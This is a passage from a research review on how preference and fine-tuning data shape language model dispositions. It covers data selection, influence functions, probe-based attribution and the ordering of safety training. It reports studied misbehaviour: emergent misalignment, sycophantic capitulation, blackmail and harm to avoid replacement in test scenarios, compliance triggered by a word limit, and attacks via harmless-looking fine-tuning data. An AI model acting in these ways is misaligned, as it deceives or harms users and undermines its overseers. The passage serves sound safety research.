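Training on less data explains almost all of the protection of general ability, since a random 5% of pairs did nearly as well as BALIGN. BALIGN's main advantage over random selection was higher preference accuracy, which exceeded even that of the full dataset. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it also reduced the loss of general ability from 0.7 points with random pairs to 0.1.

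Training Llama on the 5% of pairs that Selective DPO rated easiest lowered its general ability by 5.4 points, as much as training on the full dataset did. Selective DPO was designed to keep about half the data, so this is an extreme use of it. But the result fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the pairs most in line with the rest of the data can lead to overfitting.

### One pair, four measures of difficulty

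Take the pair about putting all one's savings into a brother's restaurant, where the chosen answer warns of the risk and the rejected one praises the plan. With invented numbers, four of the measures could give these results:

- A language model rates the answers 9 and 4. The gap of 5 makes the pair easy, and Pang and colleagues would use it for DPO.
- A separate aligned model, trained on plenty of frank advice, has an implicit reward gap of 3. The pair is easy again, so Qi and colleagues would probably leave it out.
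- Most of the other pairs in the dataset reward warm and encouraging answers. A copy of the model trained on half of them has a margin of −1 on this pair, and the validation loss is log(1 + e), or 1.31. That is well above 0.69, so the pair is hard, and Selective DPO would probably drop it.
- The starting model tends to flatter. Its average log-probability per token is −1.6 for the warning and −0.9 for the praise, so the reference margin is −0.7. The pair is hard, and BALIGN would count this against it.

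Nothing about the pair changes from one measure to the next. The rating gap depends on how much better the chosen answer is, the validation loss on what the rest of the dataset teaches, and the reference margin on the model's existing habits. The studies differ in other ways as well:

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Who computes it | Parameters of the trained model | Yardstick | Pairs to keep |
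|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Held-out DPO loss | Copies of the model being trained | 3 to 14 billion | Chat benchmarks | Easiest 50% to 81% |
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit reward gap | A separate aligned model | 2 billion (reward model), 8 billion (DPO) | RewardBench, AlpacaEval 2 | Hardest 10% |
| Pang and colleagues | External rating gap | Language models that rated the dataset | 7 to 8 billion | Chat benchmarks | All, with SFT for the hardest |
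| Zhang and colleagues | Implicit margin and loss difference | The model being trained and a copy | 0.4 to 8 billion | Chat win rate against the starting model | The middle 50% to 64% |
| Wibisono and colleagues | External reward gap | An oracle reward model | Several sizes | Results of reward-model, DPO and GRPO training | Easiest 20% |
| Kim and colleagues | Reference margin, with length and vocabulary | The starting model | 7 to 8 billion | Preference accuracy, general ability | The 5% with the lowest risk |

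### How far the results can be reconciled

It's unclear how closely the measures agree on real data. Gao and colleagues found that the gaps assigned by reward models and by GPT-4 overlapped heavily between easy, medium and difficult pairs, so these gaps were a poor guide to the validation loss. Pang and colleagues report a clear correlation between the rating gap and the validation loss on UltraFeedback. They seem to mean that the two measures agree, although they call the correlation positive, which would literally mean that pairs with larger rating gaps were harder to learn.

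Switching from one measure to another can remove the whole benefit of selection. When Pang and colleagues replaced the original ratings with a reward model's scores, MixDPO's corrected win rate fell from 14.4% to 7.1%, which is below ordinary DPO.

Wrong labels probably explain part of the disagreement. In a dataset with many wrong labels, the hardest pairs by any of these measures will include a lot of errors, so dropping those pairs will help. In a cleaner dataset, hard pairs are more likely to be informative. Gao and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, than in the cleaner Argilla-7k. But the oracle study suggests that cleaning the labels would not make hard pairs better than easy ones, at least for small models.

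The results of Qi and colleagues remain the main exception. The small advantage they found over random selection could be noise, or it could come from using a strong aligned model to find pairs that a less trained model can still learn from. To settle this, someone would have to train one model on equal numbers of pairs from both ends of each ranking, with the same number of gradient steps. For now, it seems reasonable to remove the pairs most likely to be mislabelled and to be wary of training on hard pairs alone. Any particular cut-off has much less support, because the best share to keep ranged from 5% to 81%.

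### What the rankings could do to safety data

Most of these evaluations measure general chat quality. AlpacaEval 2, for example, has a judge choose between two answers to each of 805 everyday requests. A model could win more of these comparisons while becoming more likely to help with a poisoning or to refuse harmless questions.

Two of the studies come closer to testing safety. On RewardBench's safety questions, reward models trained on Qi and colleagues' hardest 10% of pairs were more accurate than those trained on all the pairs, for all four datasets. With Skywork, training on the hardest 10% gave 84.5% accuracy on safety, against 80.1% for all the pairs, but 61.4% on reasoning, against 83.5%. A reward model only scores answers, so this doesn't show how a model trained with DPO on the same pairs would behave. The harmlessness test used by Kim and colleagues has a similar limitation, because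 a model can give the better of two existing answers a higher probability and still write something harmful itself.

Selecting by validation loss could be particularly risky for safety data. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs that reward refusing questions about poison and ten that reward answering a veterinary student's question about toxic doses. A copy of the model trained on half of this data would probably learn to favour refusal for the student too. The ten pairs would then have a high validation loss, just like mislabelled ones, and Selective DPO would drop them. A model trained on the remaining pairs would learn to refuse the student, and AlpacaEval would be unlikely to detect the change.

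## Can a disposition be traced to particular examples?

Difficulty rankings are meant to find pairs that are useful in general. A developer who finds a bad habit in a trained model wants to know which examples caused it and whether the habit would disappear without them. Researchers have traced some habits to a small part of the training data, but others seem to come from the dataset as a whole, and removing almost a quarter of it makes no difference.

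### Influence functions

Retraining without each example in turn would take 6,000 extra training runs for a dataset of 6,000 examples. Influence functions estimate the effect of each example from one trained model. Imagine giving one training example z slightly more weight in the loss. The trained parameters would end up in a slightly different place, and the model's behaviour would change with them. The rate of that change is:

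influence of z on φ = −(gradient of φ) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the loss on z)

Here φ is a number that measures the behaviour, such as how harmful the model's answers to some test questions are. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. One example can move the parameters a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all where it curves sharply, because the other examples hold them in place there. Multiplying by the inverse of H accounts for this difference.

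Suppose a model has two parameters, with curvature 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and φ rises equally with either. Example A pushes the first parameter with strength 1, and example B pushes the second with strength 0.1. Dividing each push by its parameter's curvature gives 0.1 for A and 1 for B, so B affects φ ten times as much as A, even though comparing the pushes alone would make A seem ten times as important.

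The full Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters would have about 5 × 10^19 entries, so researchers approximate it. One common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds its part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices. Another method, gradient similarity, takes less compute because it leaves out the Hessian, as the influence scores for preference pairs do. Researchers measure it with the dot product of the two gradients or with the cosine of the angle between them, which ignores their magnitudes.

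Both versions can be wrong. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but fine-tuning often stops after one pass through the data. It also describes the effect of a tiny change in one example's weight, while a developer would delete hundreds of examples at once. The real test of the scores is therefore to delete the highest-scoring examples, retrain, and see whether the behaviour changes more than it does after deleting the same number at random.

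### Which bad advice causes emergent misalignment?

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ran this test at the research group EleutherAI. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions on other subjects, such as how to put out a pan of burning oil or what it would do as ruler of the world. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 9, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. Misaligned answers were very rare before fine-tuning and made up about 45% afterwards.

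To calculate the gradient of φ, they took ten answers to each question and weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was from the average for that question. This picks out what distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones and cancels what all the answers have in common, such as being in English. They then used several methods to choose a fifth of the training data to remove, and retrained the model 12 times for each method. For comparison, they ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text.

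| Fifth of the examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential (EK-FAC) | about 40% |
| Least influential (EK-FAC) | almost 55% |
| Most harmful (WildGuard) | about 45% |
| Least harmful (WildGuard) | about 47% |

Bad advice is as redundant as refusals. Training on a random 5% of it, about 300 examples, made the model slightly more misaligned than training on the full dataset. But the examples aren't interchangeable, since one selected 5% led to a misalignment rate of up to 60% and another to only 20%. When the researchers sorted the examples by influence and trained on one tenth at a time, the misalignment rate fell fairly steadily from the top tenth to the bottom one, so the scores are informative over the whole range. Gradient similarity worked almost as well as EK-FAC.

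The published examples suggest what the scores might be measuring. In one of the most influential examples, a landscaper who wants to become an interior designer is told that the best preparation is six months of watching home renovation shows. In another, someone returning to work after three years is told to claim they were undercover for an intelligence agency. In one of the least influential, a software engineer with 14 years of experience asks for an advanced course and is given a free one for beginners. That is poor advice, but a careless adviser might well give it. Removing such mild examples leaves a more extreme dataset, which may be why misalignment rose.

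Paulo and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by having a language model rate the examples for wrongness, overconfidence, potential harm and other qualities. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence, but choosing examples by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. An example's length and loss predicted almost nothing, and loss-based scores have performed poorly elsewhere too. Part of the difference may be that some examples have less effect on everything the model learns, since training on the least influential fifth also lowered the rate of bad career advice itself, from about 95% to just under 80%.

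Finding harmful examples is a different task from finding influential ones. In a mixture of half good and half bad advice, WildGuard ranked a bad example above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 92% for EK-FAC. Yet removing the fifth of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest reduced misalignment slightly more than removing WildGuard's top fifth.

Which examples matter most also depends on the model. Two runs of the same model ranked the examples similarly, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlations were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars, and some were negative for advice about careers and education. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores still had some effect, but usually less than filtering with OLMo's own scores. A developer who reuses a filtered dataset for a new model can't count on the same result.

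The form of the examples matters as well as their content. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, so that a wrong rule about who may donate blood became a function that applied the rule. It also changed the format of other datasets, including turning insecure code into advice. These changes cut the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%. Models also became more harmful on prompts whose internal activations were close to those of the training data before fine-tuning. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, but the paper averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides much of the variation between single prompts.

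If misalignment fades with distance from the training data, an influence score for "misalignment" applies only to misalignment on the chosen questions. Paulo and colleagues did find that scores computed from half of their questions worked as well as scores from all of them, and that scores based on one type of question still worked for the other types. But the questions were all fairly short requests for advice or opinions. The ranking of training examples might be different for an AI agent with access to a company's email.

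### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

An influence score can also reflect the wrong feature of a test answer. In *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), the researchers wanted to find the training examples that had made a model malicious. The model had answered a question about revenge by recommending a black-market weapon, and its answer happened to mention identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

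They solved this by changing φ. They first found a direction v in the model's activations (the numbers it computes at one of its layers) that represents a concept such as "evil". They then used the same influence formula with φ set to v · a, where a is the vector of activations on the test answer. This measures how much each training example increases the presence of the concept, whatever words express it. For the answer about revenge, the highest-scoring examples were now about criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

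Kowal and colleagues also show that leaving out the Hessian and making further simplifications leads to two much cheaper scores:

projection difference = v · (activations on the training answer − activations on the model's own answer)

vector filter = v · (activations on the training answer)

The projection difference accounts for what the model has already learned. If the model would have given an equally evil answer anyway, the difference is about zero. The vector filter does not account for this, so it can give a high score to an answer that doesn't change the model. The vector filter is the fastest method, scoring 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for the projection difference and 1,170 for full Concept Influence (excluding Hessian preparation).

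The researchers compared these methods on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, by removing examples and retraining. Concept Influence worked best on all four. The scores that took less compute were competitive when the bad examples were about medicine or opinions. They were much less reliable when the bad examples were wrong solutions to maths problems, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely there. Training on these wrong solutions makes a model slightly more evil, even though the solutions themselves don't look evil.

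The vector filter did best on OASST1, a real dataset of human-written conversations. Training on all the English conversations raised a base model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 on a scale of 100. Training on only the 5% that the filter rated safest produced the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. All of these evil scores are so low that it is hard to tell how much the improvement matters. Instruction data is usually very redundant, which makes it less surprising that 5% of the conversations taught the model to follow instructions as well as all of them did.

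### Concentrated and diffuse causes

OLMo 2, an earlier model in the same series as OLMo 3, picked up an odd habit during DPO. It refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but if the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", it complied 95% of the time. Before DPO, it refused both versions. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced the habit to part of the 378,000 preference pairs in four steps:

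1. Take 150 harmful requests with such an instruction, which the model refused before DPO and answered after it.
2. Run the earlier model on both responses to each request, subtract its activations on the refusal from those on the harmful answer, and average the results into one vector, the probe.
3. For every preference pair, subtract the earlier model's activations on the rejected answer from those on the chosen one.
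4. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the probe.

In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with an offensive or sexual request, often one with detailed instructions on style, and the rejected answer refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and retraining reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs instead reduced harmful answers by 78% but slightly worsened performance in mathematics. Once the researchers had the probe, ranking the dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for a language-model judge, but the other two methods did better at the smallest number of removals tested.

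Twenty language models wrote the answers in this dataset, and removing every pair with an answer from the four most suspect models reduced the habit by 84%. This intervention is much less selective, since it would remove more than a third of the pairs if the 20 models had written equal shares.

A small set of examples can make a model less safe even if the examples look harmless. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which other researchers fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Many were lists or maths questions. Attacks on the model then succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Reddy and colleagues used gradient similarity, without the Hessian, to compare all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, with unsafe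 answers. Removing the most similar fifth lowered the success rate of an automated attack by up to 22%, and worked better than removing examples that a language model had judged unsafe.

The probe method failed for another behavior, sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied how often a model changes a correct answer to a factual question when the user objects, for instance by asking "Are you sure?" DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32% in OLMo 3. The researchers built a probe for sycophancy in the same way, but removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs did not reduce it.

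A search of the data for sycophantic examples found none. Users corrected a fact in only 11 conversations, and in those both answers did what the user asked. Chosen answers agreed with users no more often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When exactly one of the two answers accepted a user's false claim, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. A reader of these pairs would expect them to make the model less sycophantic, if they had any effect.

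The cause seems to be who wrote the answers. In half of the dataset, the model Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model is 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user. Training on this half alone gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. Training on the same pairs with the labels reversed gave 0.6%, far below the starting rate. Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers, and found that the results correlated at 0.83 with this quantity:

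ln (sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the chosen answers / sycophancy rate of the model that wrote the rejected ones)

Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the ratio may partly reflect a difference in size or ability. But the reversed labels show that the signal comes from the pairs themselves, because nothing else changed.

Sycophancy grew steadily with the number of random pairs in training, and reaching the full effect took at least 75,000 pairs. This helps explain why removing 60,000 pairs failed. About 200,000 remained, which was more than enough for the full effect unless the removed pairs had contained most of the signal.

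Other habits may be diffuse too. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026) describes an attempt to stop an OLMo model from telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of training documents that various attribution methods rated most responsible didn't make the model say it any less, even though fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both the word "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern". For most of the habits studied, with refusal the main exception, no method beat removing documents at random. The same methods did work on a mixture of ordinary data and data known to cause emergent misalignment. Training only on programming problems produced most of the habits other than refusal, so they may be part of acting as an assistant at all.

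### Deleting examples and replacing them

Deleting examples can't reveal a cause that the rest of the dataset also contains, as with the thousand refusals to poison a pet. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail* (2026) avoided this problem by replacing answers instead of deleting them.

Researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's training data. The model learned to doubt that the year was really 2026 and to blackmail people in a contrived test when another Gemini model had written the answers, but it largely did neither when the answers came from OLMo's own dataset. The researchers then identified the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to those prompts with OLMo's removed the confusion about dates, while deleting the prompts had almost no effect. They found the same pattern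 for blackmail with 540 prompts where either answer involved role play.

Deleting examples leaves the model with none for those situations, so it relies on what the remaining Gemini answers imply, whereas replacing them gives it different examples to follow. The difference between removing pairs and swapping their labels in OLMo 2 (63% against 78%) may be a smaller version of the same effect. Google DeepMind calls these results preliminary, and the blackmail results were noisy. Almost every change to the data affected blackmail somewhat, including adding Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts.

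An example can therefore be redundant, as the 734 date prompts nearly were, and its content can still matter.

### Examples that decide between two motives

Most demonstrations of good conduct fit more than one motive. A model that declines to help poison a dog might do so because it cares about animals, because it follows a rule against helping with crimes, or because the word "poison" makes refusal likely. Collecting more refusals like this won't show which explanation is right.

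Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this ambiguity on purpose in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model trains on synthetic documents about its model spec, the text where a developer sets out how the model should behave. In a small demonstration, they wrote two specs that described the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec attributed these tastes to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

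The cheese conversations contained no information about which value was behind them, yet copies trained on the documents but not the conversations showed the values less strongly. The fine-tuning seems to have strengthened whichever explanation the model already had.

The researchers found a similar benefit in tests where an AI agent learns that it will be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm. Training on documents about a spec on self-preservation, then fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, cut misbehaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone reduced it nearly as much. Models trained on the documents first needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to get the same result.

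Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, asked how well such a motive survives when a few examples contradict it. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. A dispatcher with the Coin motive picks the cheapest crew. One with the Charter motive follows rules about qualifications and fair turns, which never mention cost.

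One of their training examples shows how a demonstration can fit both motives. A voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days, and five crews apply. Only Kest qualifies under the Charter, with a skill rating of 5; the others have 2 or 3. Kest is also the cheapest. It charges 20 coins per sailor per day plus 105 in fees, for a total of 405, while the next cheapest crew, Uvara, charges 510. Kest is therefore the right answer under either motive. If Uvara's fees were 200 coins lower, it would be the cheapest at 310, and the two motives would lead to different answers.

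The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers with one motive or the other. They then fine-tuned each copy on 8,192 demonstrations. In one condition every demonstration fitted both motives, and in the other 164 of them, or 2%, fitted only the motive that the documents had not described. The test used voyages where the motives disagree:

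| Motive in the documents | All demonstrations fit both motives | 164 fit only the other motive |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% follow the Charter | 13% follow the Charter |
| Coin | 92% pick the cheapest crew | 46% pick the cheapest crew |

Odds make the underlying argument exact. For someone trying to work out a dispatcher's motive, each demonstration changes the odds like this:

new odds of Charter against Coin = old odds × (probability of the answer under Charter / probability of the answer under Coin)

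If both motives lead to Kest, the two probabilities are equal and the odds don't change, whether there is one such demonstration or 8,192. Now suppose a profit-seeker would pick a cheap but unqualified crew 95% of the time, and a rule-follower would do so by mistake 5% of the time. If the odds start at 9 to 1 in favour of Charter, one demonstration of that choice lowers them to about 1 to 2, and a second lowers them to about 1 to 40.

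Gradient descent can have a similar result, even though a network doesn't calculate odds. Once the model reliably gives the right answer on the ambiguous demonstrations, training on them barely changes its weights, whichever motive it used. Training on the 164 conflicting ones keeps changing the weights until the model's behavior changes. That may be how they outweighed the other 8,028, and it would also explain why the amount of reading beforehand mattered so little. However, the Charter model with 2% conflicting data became more sensitive to price rather than switching motives completely. It followed the Charter less and less as the approved crew became more expensive.

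Asking the models about their motives would not have revealed the change. The two Charter models knew the rules about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit.

These results come from a simple fictional task, mostly with one training run per condition, though the reversal also appeared in two smaller models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters. Even without contrary examples, a model's existing habits can determine its choice when the training is ambiguous. In another model, the difference between the Charter version and a control was 34 points after training on ambiguous demonstrations but only 8 after reinforcement learning on ambiguous tasks, and both versions mostly chose the cheaper crew.

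Demonstrations that clearly favour the Charter can also teach a model little about rules that never affect the answer. Five of the seven rules for choosing a crew decided cases in the fine-tuning data, which contained thousands of correct answers. The other two appeared only in the documents. Baines and colleagues found that models followed the five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air scored 53% with the documents and 19% without them.

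### When examples only look neutral

If examples that the model would get right under either motive carry no information about its motive, much of a safety dataset may do nothing to determine why the model behaves well. The sycophancy results seem to contradict this. Each preference pair looked neutral, but together the pairs made the model much more likely to give in.

There is no contradiction if "neutral" means that the two probabilities in the formula are exactly equal, because in the sycophancy data they probably weren't. A model that tends to give in to users also differs slightly in how it answers everything else, so an answer by Qwen3 32B is a little more probable from a sycophantic writer than from a firm one. If each pair multiplied the odds by only 1.0001, no reader could notice the difference, and removing a few thousand pairs would have no visible effect. But 75,000 such pairs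 would multiply the odds by about 1,800. The effect of reversing the labels is good evidence for this account, since pairs with no information about sycophancy would have given the same result either way.

The Dispatch demonstrations were neutral in the stricter sense. A program generated the voyages and worked out the answers, and each answer was just the name of a crew in a fixed format. People or models usually write real safety data in full sentences, and their style may favour one motive over another even when the decision fits both. A developer can't tell whether a set of examples is neutral by reading them, but could train two models, each on a different writer's answers, and compare their behaviour.

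Emergent misalignment may lie between these extremes. Either a malicious or a careless adviser could recommend a beginner's course to an experienced engineer, so that example is weak evidence for one over the other. Telling someone to invent a career in espionage is harder to explain as carelessness. If the model is in effect inferring what kind of adviser would write such answers, the second example should have more influence, and it does. But wrongness and overconfidence explain only part of the scores, and nobody has measured how strongly each example favours one kind of adviser over another.

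The argument also treats a motive as something a model has or lacks in general. Emergent misalignment counts against that, because it fades with distance from the training data. The misalignment did not fade this way when researchers gave models an evil character through a prompt, so fine-tuning on bad advice apparently does something different from installing a new character. Similarly, 164 demonstrations that change how a model assigns crews to ships may not change how it treats rules elsewhere.

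## Does the order of training decide which dispositions last?

In the Dispatch experiment, 164 contrary demonstrations had more effect than 190 million tokens of documents from an earlier stage of training. Results like this suggest that later training overrides earlier training. If it always did, a developer could correct almost any bad habit by putting good examples at the end of training, and anyone who fine-tuned the model afterwards could undo the correction just as easily.

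Three choices about order can affect which dispositions last. A developer chooses how to sort the examples within one training run, which of two datasets or objectives to train on first, and whether to include safety data in pretraining or only afterwards. Nobody has found a general rule for the best order, and behaviour that later training seems to have removed sometimes comes back.

### Sorting safety pairs from easy to hard

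Curriculum learning means training on easy examples before hard ones. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested it on preference pairs about safety. The models were versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B from which other developers had removed the built-in refusals, so almost all safe behaviour had to come from the new training. Before that training, the models gave harmful answers to between 73% and 94% of the prompts in each safety test.

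The researchers first filtered 92,840 pairs of answers from two public datasets, keeping only the 10,931 in which the chosen answer was safe and the rejected one was unsafe. In one dataset, 82% of the chosen answers were unsafe, because the label only marks the safer of two answers. In the other, 87% of the rejected answers were safe, because the label marks the less helpful one. For instance, a refusal to give out a senator's home address was labeled the worse answer.

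To score a pair's difficulty, they had the untrained model answer the prompt and used an embedding model to compare its answer with the two in the pair:

margin = similarity to the safe answer − similarity to the unsafe answer

If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.3, the margin is 0.5 and the pair is easy. If they are 0.4 and 0.7, the margin is −0.3 and the pair is hard. (This isn't the implicit reward margin in the DPO loss.) The training method, Staged-Competence, has three steps:

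1. Sort the pairs from easiest to hardest and divide them into three equal groups.
2. Train on the easiest group with DPO, starting with only its easiest pairs and letting harder ones join as training goes on.
3. Make the resulting model the new reference model, then do the same with the next group.

After standard DPO on the same pairs, the harmful response rate was 23.5%, averaged over the three models and three sets of unfamiliar prompts. Staged-Competence lowered it to 9.9%. The average success rate of five kinds of jailbreak attack also fell, from 37.4% to 20.9%. The models still refused almost no harmless prompts, though their scores on a broad knowledge test dropped by one to three points.

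The method cut the harmful response rate by about three quarters both for kinds of harm that were rare in the training data (from 29.7% to 7.5%) and for common kinds (from 16.5% to 4.4%). Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the improvement was larger for rare harms, which is true in percentage points, but the proportional reductions are so similar that the method doesn't seem to help with rare harms in particular. The original models, with their safety training intact, also had little left to gain, and their largest improvement on any test was about three points.

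### Which part of the staged method works?

Kumar and colleagues also tested simpler methods, which makes it possible to compare the parts. These are the harmful response rates, averaged over the three sets of prompts:

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B | Yi 1.5 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO, random order | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Sorted from easy to hard | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
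| Three stages with new reference models, random order within each | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Growing pool of pairs, one stage | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

Of the single ingredients, the growing pool helped most. However, it changes more than the order. Pairs that join the pool early have more chances to come up, so the model trains on them more often. After a fraction u of the run, the pool contains roughly the easiest √u of the pairs. A pair with rank d, where 0 is the easiest and 1 the hardest, therefore joins when u reaches d². If the software draws evenly from the pool, and the run is as long as five ordinary passes through the data, adding up the pair's chances gives:

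expected number of uses ≈ 10 × (1 − d)

The easiest pairs come up about ten times, those of middling difficulty five times, and the hardest almost never. The hardest quarter of the pairs gets only 6% of the training, so the growing pool is partly a way of dropping hard pairs. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that leaving out hard pairs improved chat quality, while sorting the remaining ones made little difference.

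Dropping hard pairs can't be the whole explanation, though. Simple sorting uses every pair equally often, and it still lowered the harmful response rate by 4.2 points on average, although for Qwen the change was smaller than the variation between runs. The full staged method gives each third of the data an equal share of the training, so hard pairs count for much more than they do with a single growing pool, yet it worked better.

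Some of the extra safety may come from the new reference models making training stronger, regardless of the pairs' difficulty. In DPO, a pair's weight shrinks as the model learns it. When the trained model becomes the new reference, all margins return to zero and all weights to 0.5, even for pairs that earlier training had made easy. The model can then move further from its starting point than it would in an ordinary run. By the end, the gap between the log-probabilities of safe and unsafe answers was about 2.5 times as large as after standard DPO.

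Two control runs would help show how much of the safety improvement comes from the order of the training pairs. One would shuffle the pairs but use each as often as the curriculum does. The other would update the reference model on the same schedule but include pairs of every difficulty in each stage. Without these runs, the results show only that the whole procedure improves safety in these models.

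### The same examples in different orders

A cleaner way to study order is to train on the same examples in two runs that differ only in which block comes first. Siboni and Rostami (2026) did this in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, using questions about neuroscience papers. They had a language model write eight types of question, including definitions, multiple-choice questions and critiques of a study's methods.

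They first shuffled all the types together and measured how training on each one affected accuracy on the others, producing what they call a transfer map. For Qwen3-32B, replacing an average type with definitions raised accuracy on two-step questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence, by 5.3 points. Replacing it with critiques lowered accuracy by 9.7 points. The map predicted how well unseen mixtures would do with less than half the error of assuming that the mixture made no difference.

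The researchers then asked whether the map could also predict the effect of order. They trained models on two types of question in consecutive blocks, once in each order, and tested them on a third type. They expected higher accuracy when the type with the better effect on the test came last. Including runs with the two types shuffled together, the experiment took 99 training runs. These are the main results for a model with 4 billion parameters:

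| Types in training | Test questions | Change in accuracy when the better type came last |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, critiques | Two-step | +9.6 points |
| Single-answer multiple choice, causal explanations | Definitions | +2.1 (unclear) |
| Two-step, multiple-answer choice | Causal explanations | −0.3 (unclear) |
| Two-step, single-answer choice | Causal explanations | −0.7 (unclear) |
| Definitions, multiple-answer choice | Causal explanations | −5.5 points |

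Only one of the five pairs confirmed the prediction, and one contradicted it. "Unclear" means the confidence interval included zero, which is common here because each order had only three runs. The result for definitions and critiques, the pair that confirmed the prediction, also held in models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. But the map failed as a general guide to order. A further pair, which the researchers chose as a control before measuring its transfer effects, also showed the opposite of the predicted result.

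The usual training settings may hide part of the effect of order. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so the last block changes the model less than it otherwise would. In one experiment, Siboni and Rostami kept the learning rate constant, and the benefit of putting definitions last grew from 9.6 to 15.1 points.

Training on critiques and then definitions did 7.8 points better than shuffling the two. But in the pair that contradicted the prediction, putting the supposedly better type last did 3.8 points worse than shuffling. Separating the data into blocks is therefore risky for a developer who hasn't tested both orders.

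These questions tested factual knowledge rather than dispositions, so the numbers don't carry over to alignment. Training blocks can still conflict in alignment, though. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiment, harmlessness training weakened helpfulness preferences learned earlier. Knowing how the two goals affect each other in a mixture may not be enough to tell whether the reverse order would be better, so a developer would need to train on the same pairs in both orders.

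### When should safety data first appear?

Safety data can also enter much earlier, during pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. They added safety data from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, the models trained only on text that a filter had rated as safe. The researchers made the safety data from harmful web pages, rewriting some as passages that explained the danger and turning the worst into conversations in which an assistant refused a harmful request. In some runs, they also inserted a special tag throughout harmful passages.

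The best time to start adding safety data during pretraining depended on how the model later produced its answers. With ordinary sampling, models were usually safest when the data was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and this held both before and after instruction tuning. The timing mattered most after further fine-tuning on school mathematics, when starting at 20% worked best.

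Sam and colleagues also tried a decoding method that uses the tag. It generates ten continuations in parallel and repeatedly discards the half that the model rates most likely to be followed by the tag. With this method, including the safety data from the start generally worked best, probably because the model had more time to learn what the tag meant. The exception was attacks with optimised strings of tokens, which models resisted better when the safety data was introduced 20% or 60% of the way through training.

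Including safety data from the start did not obviously reduce general ability. Average accuracy on seven tests was 37.2% with that data and 36.1% without any.

Models that started on safety data earlier also trained on more of it, a weakness in the design that the researchers acknowledge. They argue that the amount can't explain the results, because more safety data didn't consistently make models safer. But a medium amount might work best regardless of timing. Separating the two effects would require giving every model the same number of safety tokens and changing only when they appear. Each starting point also seems to have been tested with only one pretraining run.

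### Early exposure and later forgetting

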